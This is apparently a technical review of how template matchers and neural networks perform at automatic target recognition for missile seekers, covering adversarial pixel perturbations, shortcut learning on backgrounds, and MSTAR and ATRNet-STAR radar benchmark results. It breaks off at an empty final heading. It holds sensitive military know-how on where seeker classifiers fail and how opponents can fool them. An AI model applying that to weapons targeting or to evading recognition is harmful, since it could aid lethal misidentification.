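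Most of these results assume that the conditions of use stay fixed, a limitation that *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) also identifies in existing theory. In a war the enemy changes its vehicles and tactics, so even a sound measurement can go out of date.

### Small changes that add up

The theory so far concerns changes that happen by themselves, but an opponent can also choose a change that causes an error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can be enough.

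Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a score adds them up with a weight of +1 or −1 on each. Changing every pixel by 0.01 is a shift of two or three steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If every pixel with a weight of +1 gets brighter and every pixel with a weight of −1 gets darker, the changes add up, and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

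The shift in score from coordinated pixel changes grows with the number of pixels, while the shift from random changes grows only with the square root of that number. The ratio of the two is 10 at 100 pixels and 1,000 at a million. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore shows little about how it will respond to a computed pattern.

Template matching also uses a weighted sum. The numerator of r equals Σ(tᵢ − t̄)wᵢ, where the weights are the template's deviations from its mean. Subtracting w̄ makes no difference because these deviations add up to zero. Templates are therefore not immune in principle.

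The size of the effect depends on how far the score is from the threshold. Suppose a patch of ground has a contrast (the standard deviation of its pixels) of 0.2 and a score of r = 0. Adding the template's pattern with a contrast of 0.01 raises r only to about 0.05. To raise r to a threshold of 0.6, the added pattern needs a contrast of 0.15, which is strong enough to form a visible picture of the target. A false match with a template therefore tends to look like the target, at least in outline.

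A classifier's learned weights need not form a recognisable picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. After coordinated changes to the images of up to a quarter of the brightness scale, it misclassified 99%, though people could still read the digits easily. To human observers, the most damaging pattern of changes looked unrelated to threes or sevens. Since this classifier had only one layer, depth cannot be the sole cause of the weakness.

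A deep network has more layers, which can enlarge a small change as it passes through, and its weights in effect differ from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a single weighted sum, can in principle resist such changes by representing a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training doesn't reward this. When they trained a multi-layer network on altered digits, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the rate at 86% to 90%, as expected from the arithmetic. The improved network's confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%.

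Whether the arithmetic explains deep networks is disputed, because it treats the network as a single weighted sum near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the altered images lay across many regions with different effective weights, which contradicts that assumption. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. In small models, changing either the overlap or the vulnerability changed the other. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism.

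Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric cause. They collected small colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, that a network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the class. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently label differently. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer directions resisted attack better.

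The effect of picture size is better supported than any explanation for it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled the same photographs to different resolutions and tested a range of networks. At higher resolutions, smaller changes were enough to fool the networks, even those designed to resist such changes. Real photographs did not meet the assumptions of the usual mathematical proofs, so the paper leaves the cause open. The Italian defence company Leonardo part-funded the work. The results imply that sharper sensors have a drawback, because they help a seeker recognise targets but also give an opponent more pixels to alter.

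### Learning the wrong clue

A classifier can also fail without an opponent if training has taught it to use a spurious feature, something that accompanies a target type in the training images but isn't part of the target. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it works on ordinary test images and fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

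The shape, position and number of white pixels each gave the right answer in the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network used. The same would apply to a network trained on photographs of tanks on churned mud and trucks on roads. A network that detected mud would score as well as one that detected tanks until the seeker encountered a tank on a road or a tractor in a field.

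Training tends to favour whichever clue is easiest to learn. In the earlier softmax example, a network that gave the correct type a probability of 94% had an error of only 0.07. If mud alone is enough to reach 94%, further training corrects the network very little and is unlikely to teach it about turrets. Geirhos and colleagues say that larger data sets rarely remove shortcuts, because the same associations recur in them. The design of the network can exclude some shortcuts. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have used the position of the stars.

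LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this behaviour for a two-layer network. In their artificial data, the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in nearly every example but has no real connection with it. The network learns the third input first, which suppresses its learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends towards 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and towards zero on those where it doesn't. If the third input disagreed with the label in 1% of examples, average accuracy would still be about 99%.

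The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions stay a fixed share of the training data, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn the real rule, though it also keeps the spurious one. This suggests that training on photographs of tanks on roads and trucks in mud would help, but the network might still use the mud as a cue.

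A template can also include a spurious feature, such as a strip of ground that an analyst left around the vehicle in the stored picture, but anyone who looks at the template can see it. The idea of a spurious feature is harder to apply to a network, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a common formal definition of a shortcut. The theory gives reason to suspect that a network may have learned a shortcut, but it cannot be used to identify the shortcut in a particular seeker.

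### Predictions that experiments can test

These results indicate the direction of the effects but not their size on real seekers. Experimenters can check the following predictions.

| Test | Template matching | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same source as the library or training set | Near the best possible if signature and noise are known, worse if targets vary | Error close to the earlier test result |
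| Viewing angle or equipment missing from the library or training set | Score falls with r, by an amount engineers can calculate | Error may rise, by an amount that theory cannot forecast |
| Familiar target on a new background | Little loss on the target itself, but new clutter may cause false matches | Large loss if the network has learned the background |
| Computed pattern compared with random noise of equal strength | The pattern moves the score more, but a false match takes a visible resemblance to the target | The pattern does far more harm, especially with many pixels |
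| Object of an unknown type | Usually a low score against every template | Possibly high confidence in a wrong type |

The background test is the clearest way to show that the warning about shortcuts does not apply to a particular classifier. If experimenters put the same vehicles on unfamiliar ground and the classifier's error rate hardly changes, it was not relying on the old ground.

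## Laboratory comparisons on the same images

To measure how much a learned classifier improves on a template matcher, an experimenter has to give both the same training images and the same unseen test images. Few published studies do this. Most compare networks with each other or compare scores from separate papers. Nearly all the public evidence comes from radar images of parked vehicles, because the US military released a large set of them in the 1990s and researchers have used it ever since.

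### Ten vehicles seen by radar

A synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from an aircraft or satellite. A longer antenna gives a sharper picture, so the radar sends pulses as it flies past and combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. It works at night and through cloud, but its pictures look little like photographs. Metal corners and flat plates reflect strongly in some directions and weakly in others, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. A small change of angle can rearrange the points. *Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020), a presentation from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, illustrates this with four images of a T-72 tank taken one degree apart.

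The public image set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Its standard part covers ten vehicle types: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle in the middle and each pixel covering about 30 centimetres of ground.

Under the standard condition, researchers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, called the depression angle, and test on images taken at 15 degrees. With one example of each vehicle, that gives 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images. Extended conditions introduce larger differences between the training and test images, such as in the depression angle, the version of the vehicle or the amount of noise.

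These tests leave out much of a seeker's work. The vehicle is already in the centre of the image, so the classifier doesn't have to find it. It only has to choose among ten known types. MSTAR does include a decoy object, but most researchers omit it, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well the classifier rejects non-targets.

### Scores collected from separate papers

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, collected published MSTAR accuracies for dozens of methods without rerunning them. For the most common tests, they grouped papers that used the same vehicles and angles, but some researchers had cropped the images to 64 by 64 pixels and others had not. Cropping removes surrounding ground that may help a classifier, so a gap of one or two percentage points between methods means little. Across all papers, Kechagias-Stamatis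 and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one. Researchers also knew the test images in advance and could tune their methods to them.

None of the survey's method families is a plain correlation matcher that computes r, but two come close because they compare a new image with stored examples. One matches the positions and strengths of the brightest reflections, known as scattering centres, with those in stored images. The other, sparse representation, tries to rebuild the new image by adding up a few stored ones and chooses the vehicle type whose images give the smallest error.

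Suppose a three-pixel image is (2, 6, 1). Doubling one stored view of a tank, (1, 3, 0), and adding another, (0, 0, 1), reproduces the image exactly. The best combination of two stored views of a truck, (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), leaves an error of about 3 (the square root of the summed squared differences), so the method labels the image a tank. Many versions of this method adjust the stored images during training to separate the types better, which makes them partly learned.

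Under the standard condition, learned classifiers were the most accurate. When the set contained one example of each vehicle, all methods averaged 99.1%, and convolutional networks beat sparse representation by only 0.7 points. When training and testing covered several examples of the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and the T-72, the average fell to 96.5% and the networks' lead grew to about 4 points. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf suggest that sparse methods shrink the images and lose the fine details that vary between two vehicles of the same type. This is consistent with matched-filter theory, in which a stored signature is hard to outperform until the real one varies.

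One of the two best methods on whole images in the harder version was a kind of matcher. It passed each image through the early layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs, without retraining it on radar images, and identified the target by finding the stored training image with the most similar output.

The ranking of the methods was less clear under extended conditions. In the most common extended test, researchers trained the methods on three vehicle types at 17 degrees and tested them on the same three at 30 and 45 degrees. Guessing would score about 33%. The table below gives six of the 18 methods the survey lists.

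| Method | Accuracy at 30° | Accuracy at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse representation with a learned set of stored images | 98.71% | 91.72% |
| Sparse representation, with scattering centres for doubtful cases | 99.07% | 83.39% |
| Scattering centres combined with whole-image brightness | 96.76% | 72.12% |
| Convolutional network trained with extra generated images | 98.61% | 74.48% |
| Convolutional network combined with sparse representation | 99.61% | 70.87% |
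| Local image features with sparse representation | 68.58% | 36.32% |

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report average accuracies of 98.15% at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45 degrees. The 18 listed methods have lower averages, 96.4% and 73.2%, but the drop is about as large. A method can therefore score 99% at 30 degrees and still misidentify one vehicle in four from a steeper angle. A diving missile would view its target from steep angles.

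Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf conclude that deep learning is more robust under standard conditions and sparse representation is more robust under extended ones. Their evidence for the second claim is weak, because the angle test included only one method based mainly on a convolutional network, and it scored 74.48%, close to the average. The families also performed similarly in most of the other extended tests. With added noise, a combination of sparse representation and scattering centres came first by a negligible margin. With coarser images, most methods stayed around 95% and one network reached 100%. A network also did best on unfamiliar versions of the BMP-2. When researchers hid up to half of the vehicle, most families still did well.

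These figures are now history. Most of the networks had about four convolutional layers, far fewer than later ones.

### A template matcher and a network on identical data

Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues (2022) ran a much fairer test in *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning*, training a template matcher and a network on one set of images and testing both on another. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work. The training images were simulated from three-dimensional models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, and the test images were the real ones taken at 15 degrees. This is harder than the standard condition, in which the training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground.

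The template matcher kept the brightest pixels of each image, sorted them into a few brightness levels, compared the result with every stored image and chose the type with the highest correlation. It was right about 79% of the time.

The network started as the same template matcher. The researchers filled its first layer with the stored images, using one large grid of weights for every 5 degrees around each vehicle. Training could then adjust these images to separate the vehicles better. It also changed how a final layer combined the match scores for all ten types, so that a strong match with one type could count for or against another. The trained network made about 8 errors per 100 vehicles, down from 21.

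Both methods started from the same simulated images, so better training data can't explain the difference. The trained grids still resembled the vehicles, so a person could inspect them much as they would a template library.

The 13 points are an estimate of what the whole system added, not of the effect of learning alone. The network gave more weight to stored views near an estimate of the vehicle's direction, which a second network supplied, whereas the template matcher searched every view. Masarik and colleagues say that knowing the direction reduces false matches, so a template matcher with the same estimate might have scored above 79%, but this was not tested. The network's training also included shifted and noisy copies of the images.

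The network estimated the vehicle's direction to within 10 degrees in 96.3% of MSTAR images (ignoring which end was the front), compared with 84.4% for a conventional method that searches for long straight edges. This network, too, was trained only on simulated images.

On the standard test, the template-based network reached 99.3%. Masarik and colleagues attach little importance to that result because the training and test images are so alike that almost any reasonable method can do well.

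### Sandia's pattern matcher

Sandia has developed radar target recognition for more than 30 years, and its main method is still based on templates. Multinomial pattern matching, as Richards describes it, first ranks the pixels of an image by brightness and sorts them into a few levels, for example four. *Multinomial pattern matching revisited* (2015) explains that this makes the result less sensitive to overall brightness, which varies a great deal in radar images. A template then records how often each pixel fell into each level in the training images. For a pixel k and a level m, the estimated share is

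f = (count + ν) / (N + νM)

where the count is the number of training images in which pixel k was at level m, N is the number of training images, M is the number of levels, and ν is a small constant that keeps a level nobody has seen from having a share of zero.

With ten training images, four brightness levels and a ν of 1 added to each level's count, a level that a turret pixel had in nine of the ten images gets a share of 10/14, or 71%. A level that never occurred at that pixel gets 1/14, or 7%. The program turns these shares into penalties, which are higher for rarer levels, and scores a new image by adding up the penalties for its pixels. A lower total means a better match, and the program can answer "none of these" if the total for every target is above a set limit. An investigator can trace every part of the score to a pixel.

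Richards tested the method with SAMPLE, a public set that pairs real MSTAR images with simulated ones. He built templates for four vehicles from simulated images, adjusted the scores with ten real images of each, and tested on all the real images. The matcher assigned a label to only 51.6% of the images of the four vehicles, and 89.1% of those labels were correct. Out of 100 such images, it would identify about 46 correctly, misidentify 6 and reject 48. It also rejected most images of a fifth vehicle that had no template.

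These 46 correct identifications are not directly comparable with the 79% from Masarik and colleagues' template matcher. That program had to assign every image to one of ten types, whereas Richards's had only four types and could leave an image unidentified. Richards also gave his program the vehicle's direction to within 20 degrees. He argues that military users will accept a low probability of detection to obtain a low false-alarm rate, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that trade-off.

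In *Neural Network Approaches for Enabling Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), Vineyard, Kagie and colleagues at Sandia ran more than 50 neural network models on MSTAR and SAMPLE. In a separate test on MSTAR, they used multinomial pattern matching as the baseline for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. In their conclusions, they report state-of-the-art accuracy for the research as a whole but don't say how the two methods compared.

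*Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) describes a working Sandia system in which machine learning discarded clutter and multinomial pattern matching, a template method, then identified the vehicle. The templates came entirely from simulated images and covered 34 military vehicles in a demonstration for the US Army. Bray and Erteza say that Sandia's recognition software had been field-tested on the F-35 fighter and on a test aircraft for JointSTARS, a ground-surveillance plane.

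In an early experiment with the clutter stage, a network trained on nine MSTAR vehicles and on natural clutter missed 17 of 2,929 vehicle images and mistook 5 of 20,325 clutter images for vehicles. The experiment left out buildings and other man-made objects, which look more like vehicles than trees do, and this preliminary version did not go into the working system. Sandia's older system had been reasonably good at telling vehicles apart but too poor at rejecting clutter, so its engineers used learning to reject clutter and kept a matcher, which people could inspect, for the final identification.

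### Infrared ships

Missile seekers use infrared cameras more often than imaging radar against ships and vehicles at close range, but there are fewer public comparisons on infrared images. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a Cranfield University doctoral thesis funded by the missile maker MBDA, is one of the few that address a seeker directly.

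The main obstacle was the lack of a suitable set of labelled infrared pictures of warships. Westlake built three-dimensional models of ships, gave their surfaces thermal properties and generated 972,000 labelled pictures with varying seas and background clutter. He trained the YOLOv3 detection network on these pictures and tested it on a real infrared sequence with heavy clutter. After further changes to the training, including adding partly labelled visible-light photographs, the network reached an F-score of 0.945. Westlake describes this as the first time a network trained on synthetic data had successfully detected military ships in longwave infrared.

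The F-score combines precision (P), the share of reports that are correct, with recall (R), another name for the probability of detection:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A network with precision and recall both at 94.5% would have an F1 score of 0.945, but so would one with 90% precision and 99.5% recall, or one with 99.5% precision and 90% recall. The difference is large for a missile near a shipping lane, because at 90% precision one in ten of the network's reports is false, whereas at 90% recall it misses one ship in ten.

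Westlake then compared YOLOv3 with two other networks on visible and near-infrared images of harbour traffic in Singapore. YOLOv3 was three times faster than the more accurate of the other two and 3% less accurate. Speed matters because a seeker has to process each frame in flight. The comparison included no rule-based or template-matching seeker, so it doesn't show whether the network would improve on the methods already in service.

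Neither result measures resistance to countermeasures. The thesis discusses decoy launchers and other ship defences in its introduction, but its F-score comes from a sequence with clutter, and the Singapore pictures show civilian traffic. A network that finds ships against waves and coastline may still mistake a decoy for a ship.

### Recent tests without a template baseline

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that networks now score about 99% on the standard MSTAR test, but questions how much of that score comes from the vehicle. Such a high score also leaves little room to measure an advantage over other methods. Researchers have therefore moved to harder tests, but they mostly leave the older methods out of them.

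No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a plain template matcher. *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) tests a method closer to the older tradition, which breaks images down into a small number of shared parts. The features from every competing method go into the same final classifier, which makes the comparison fairer. The new method scored 95.11% with all 2,747 standard training images, which is below the usual score for neural networks.

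*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) compares methods that train on fewer images, and the competing methods are all networks or ways of generating extra training images. One of the networks scored 77.86% with a small sample and 95.54% with the full set. Performance with small samples matters for weapons because an army may have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle. A template baseline would be most useful in this case, since a template matcher can start from one stored image per view.

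Training on simulated images is another way around the shortage. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, tested more than 30 networks on SAMPLE, using 806 simulated training images and 539 real test images. Because chance affects every run, he trained each network 100 times and reported the spread as well as the average. Keeping each image's 400 brightest pixels and sorting them into six levels, a technique from pattern matching, usually worked best. Networks designed for radar, including the one that Masarik and colleagues built from templates, generally did better than networks designed for photographs, but this study also left out the original template matcher.

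Newer data sets also show that 99% on MSTAR does not generalize. On one split of the FAST-Vehicle data set, the three radar networks compared in *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) scored between 53.57% and 58.79%. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, and argues that outdated data and a lack of standard benchmarks are holding the field back. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace how networks have come to use older ideas such as scattering centres, but they do not rerun every family of methods on a common test.

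The best public measurement of what learning adds to a template is still the 2022 comparison of 79% with 92%, which used ten vehicles in centred radar images and software from one research group. Missile makers and armed forces don't publish equivalent results for their seekers, so both the templates and the networks in service may be better than the academic ones. Researchers could partly address the 2022 test's narrow scope with little effort by running a template matcher on the same ATRNet-STAR images as the networks.

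## Tests with changed conditions and misleading backgrounds

In the standard MSTAR test, neither the vehicles nor the ground around them changes much between training and testing, so a score of 99% doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognise the vehicles or the ground. Experimenters can find out by hiding one of them or by testing on new ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a preprint by Mousa Shaya, reports both kinds of test on MSTAR and on the much larger ATRNet-STAR set.

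### Images with the vehicle removed

Shaya covered the middle of every image with a black square and trained a network on what was left. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional design pretrained on ordinary photographs. The square was the same size in every image, so it gave no hint of the vehicle's size. On MSTAR it measured 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3% of the test images, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types.

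Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so Shaya placed an 80-by-80-pixel square over each one. The network scored 63.3% across 40 vehicle types. The square's position could have helped identify the vehicle, but a network given only the outline of the visible area scored 5.2%.

| What the network received in training and testing | MSTAR, 10 types | ATRNet-STAR, 40 types |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
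| Surroundings, with the vehicle hidden | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Chance level | 10% | 2.5% |

A small network trained from scratch on MSTAR scored 80.6% on whole images and 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on a large network or on pretraining on photographs.

These scores measure how much information the surroundings contain. They don't show that a network trained on whole images uses that information, because the square around the vehicle was enough to score 98.5% on MSTAR. The surroundings may also contain traces of the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a radar shadow on flat ground is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so the end of the shadow may lie outside the black square.

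The random division of ATRNet-STAR's images, 70% for training and 30% for testing, probably raised the score too. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random division puts some in each set. A network could then do well by recognising the spot where a vehicle was parked.

### A fault older than deep learning

According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods reached high MSTAR scores by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Shaya doesn't name the methods. Some may have been small neural networks, which researchers had tried on radar images in the 1990s. But according to Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*,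 networks only became popular in the field around the 2010s, when convolutional designs arrived, so modern deep learning can't explain what Schumacher's teams found.

Clutter can also cause errors when a template includes a strip of ground. If the radar images the same spot again from almost the same angle, the ground also raises r, and the matcher may choose the vehicle type whose template includes that ground even if the vehicle itself matches poorly. Trimming the template to the vehicle's outline prevents this.

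MSTAR made it easy to match vehicles to backgrounds, because images of one vehicle type often share a background, as Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Its makers used three stretches of grassland, but most of the public images come from one location, according to *ATRNet-STAR*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) add in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and moisture of grass can change its radar echo. The collection details that might explain the link between vehicles and backgrounds are not public.

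### How much an ordinary network relies on the ground

Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. They used published outlines that divide each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter.

| Areas left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
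| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter cut the accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. Accuracy also differed widely between vehicle types. With only the vehicle visible, the network identified 99% of the anti-aircraft guns but only 3% of the howitzers. With only the clutter visible, it identified 97% of the trucks, though Belloni and colleagues suggest that "truck" may have been its default answer for uncertain images.

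Part of the fall comes from the large black areas left when the background is removed, which are absent from the whole images used in training. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% in 2018 with vehicles cut out of their background, so the vehicle contains enough information for a network trained to use it. Geng and colleagues avoided black areas by replacing the clutter in the test images with other clutter. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, which is probably a fairer estimate of the harm from a changed background than Belloni's 33%.

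Li and colleagues expressed the network's reliance on clutter as a single number, the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, who in this case are the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. The regions enter the image one at a time, and each region's value is the average gain when it enters, over every possible order:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(regions already present + i) − v(regions already present)]

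Here v is the network's result with those regions visible. Belloni's accuracies provide an example if we assume that a completely black image scores 10%. The three regions can be added in six orders. Clutter adds 13 points in each of the two orders where it comes first, 31 when it comes second, after the vehicle, 11 when it comes second, after the shadow, and 65 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is (13 + 13 + 31 + 11 + 65 + 65) / 6 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points to the vehicle and 13.5 to the shadow. The three averages add up to the 88 points between 10% and 98%, and the clutter's share is 37.5%.

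Li and colleagues used the network's score for the correct type instead of its accuracy, and filled hidden areas with faint noise. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the largest share and the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, so high accuracy did not mean that a network relied less on clutter. In a much smaller network, the clutter's share rose early in training, which is consistent with the theoretical result that networks learn the easiest clue first. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's contribution in this network was negative.

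Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's score for a type, have produced contradictory results. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used them on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) uses the same technique and concludes that clutter played no role in a network trained on MSTAR. Networks do differ in how much they rely on clutter, as the range from 27% to 50% shows, but none of Li's eight came near zero. Heat maps also describe only a network's response to an unchanged image. Swapping the ground directly tests the effect of the background, and the results of those tests support Heiligers and Huizing.

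### Testing on new ground

ATRNet-STAR includes an official test for new surroundings. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology used a drone-mounted radar to image the vehicles in five kinds of place. For the test, networks train on images from sandstone and bare soil, then classify vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland.

| What Shaya's network received | Unseen images, same scenes as in training | New scenes |
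|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings, with the vehicle hidden | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The surroundings lost nearly all their value on new ground, which also suggests that they contained little information about the vehicle's shadow. A network given whole images did 8 points worse than one given only the square, so the old background had become misleading.

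Most of the loss has another cause, however. Even the network that received only the square fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that drop may still be due to the background, because the square measured 80 by 80 pixels and the median box around a vehicle only 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was typically ground. The vehicles' own appearance also changed. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, buildings and trees in a factory or a wood can block the radar's view, and echoes from nearby tall objects can overlap the vehicle's.

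Of the 40 vehicle types, 29 appeared in the training images only on sandstone, so the network had little chance to learn that a vehicle stays the same when the ground changes. The training images showed each vehicle at 30-degree intervals and the city images at 5-degree intervals, so the city test also included new viewing directions. These were probably not the main problem, since the network scored only slightly higher on the factory images (23.9%) than on the city images (22.2%), even though the factory images had the same 30-degree spacing as the training images.

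The ATRNet-STAR team ran ten networks on the same test and got scores between 12.9% and 33.6%. In the woods, ConvNeXt scored 4.2%, although only 11 types occur there. Changing the radar frequency lowered scores far less. ConvNeXt still scored 88.4% when the team trained it on one frequency band and tested it on a higher one.

Training on radar images beforehand didn't solve the problem either. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that learns from a large general collection before users adapt it to their own task. Its makers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. In Shaya's tests, it matched ConvNeXt on whole images but scored higher than ConvNeXt with the vehicle hidden, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a network a great deal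 about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this.

On whole images of new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt scored 22.8%. The ATRNet-STAR team found the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%, so the ranking depends on how each team trained the networks. These scores are far too low for either network to be reliable on unfamiliar ground.

These results are harder to translate into a weapon's error rate. ATRNet-STAR contains 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles, all civilian, and confusing two makes of car counts as an error in its accuracy figures. A seeker that only has to tell tanks from everything else has an easier task. Shaya worked alone, used only image brightness, and relied mainly on one network design, though the code is public and each result is an average over three training runs.

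Neither Shaya nor the ATRNet-STAR team ran a template matcher. Trees that hide half a vehicle would lower a template matcher's score too, so the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% doesn't by itself show that deep learning does worse than template matching.

### Gaps in the viewing angle

In a separate experiment, Shaya trained ConvNeXt on some of ATRNet-STAR's depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested it on the others. Each target type had 230 training images regardless of the number of angles, so networks trained on more angles didn't also have more data. The results depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle.

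| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% | 36.7% to 72.5% |
| 30 degrees | 39% | 29.7% to 47.4% |
| 45 degrees | 26% | 22.4% to 29.7% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on unseen images from that angle, so accuracy fell most over the first 15 degrees of change. The wide range in the top row comes largely from differences between angles. Networks trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but those trained at 45 degrees scored only 41.6% at 60. Shadows and reflections probably change fastest at steep angles, which would matter for a missile that dives on its target.

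Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Networks trained at 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3% at 45 degrees, almost the same as networks trained at 30 degrees alone. Training at 15 and 30 degrees lowered the score to 63.9%, since half the images came from an angle further from the test angle. The outcome might differ with many more images at every angle. Shaya did not test gaps smaller than 15 degrees.

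An army is likely to have complete sets of images for some vehicles and patchy sets for others. To imitate this, Shaya used training images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at both the old angle and the test angle, and of the other 10 at the old angle only. Shaya rotated the groups until every type had been in the group with incomplete images.

| Training angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the incomplete types when the other 30 had them | Accuracy on the 30 complete types |
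|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 degrees | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15 and 45 degrees | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15 and 60 degrees | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Training on images of some vehicle types at the test angle made the network worse at recognising the others, although every type had the same total of 230 images. In the bottom row, it labelled 89.5% of the images of incomplete types as one of the 30 complete types, compared with 75% for random guessing. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of a steep angle with the types it was trained on at that angle. A user who checked only the complete types would not notice the problem. A weapon with this flaw could label an enemy or civilian vehicle as a familiar target if the training data had no images of that vehicle at that angle.

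Shaya describes these errors as confident identifications, but the results count only the labels, not the percentages behind them. The preprint also proposes a safeguard in which the system, which always knows its sensor's angle, calculates the gap between that angle and the nearest stored image of each type and passes the decision to a human analyst when the gap is large. A seeker without a data link can't consult an analyst, but its designer could make it reject targets at angles where the library is incomplete.

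### A general's remark and a story about tanks

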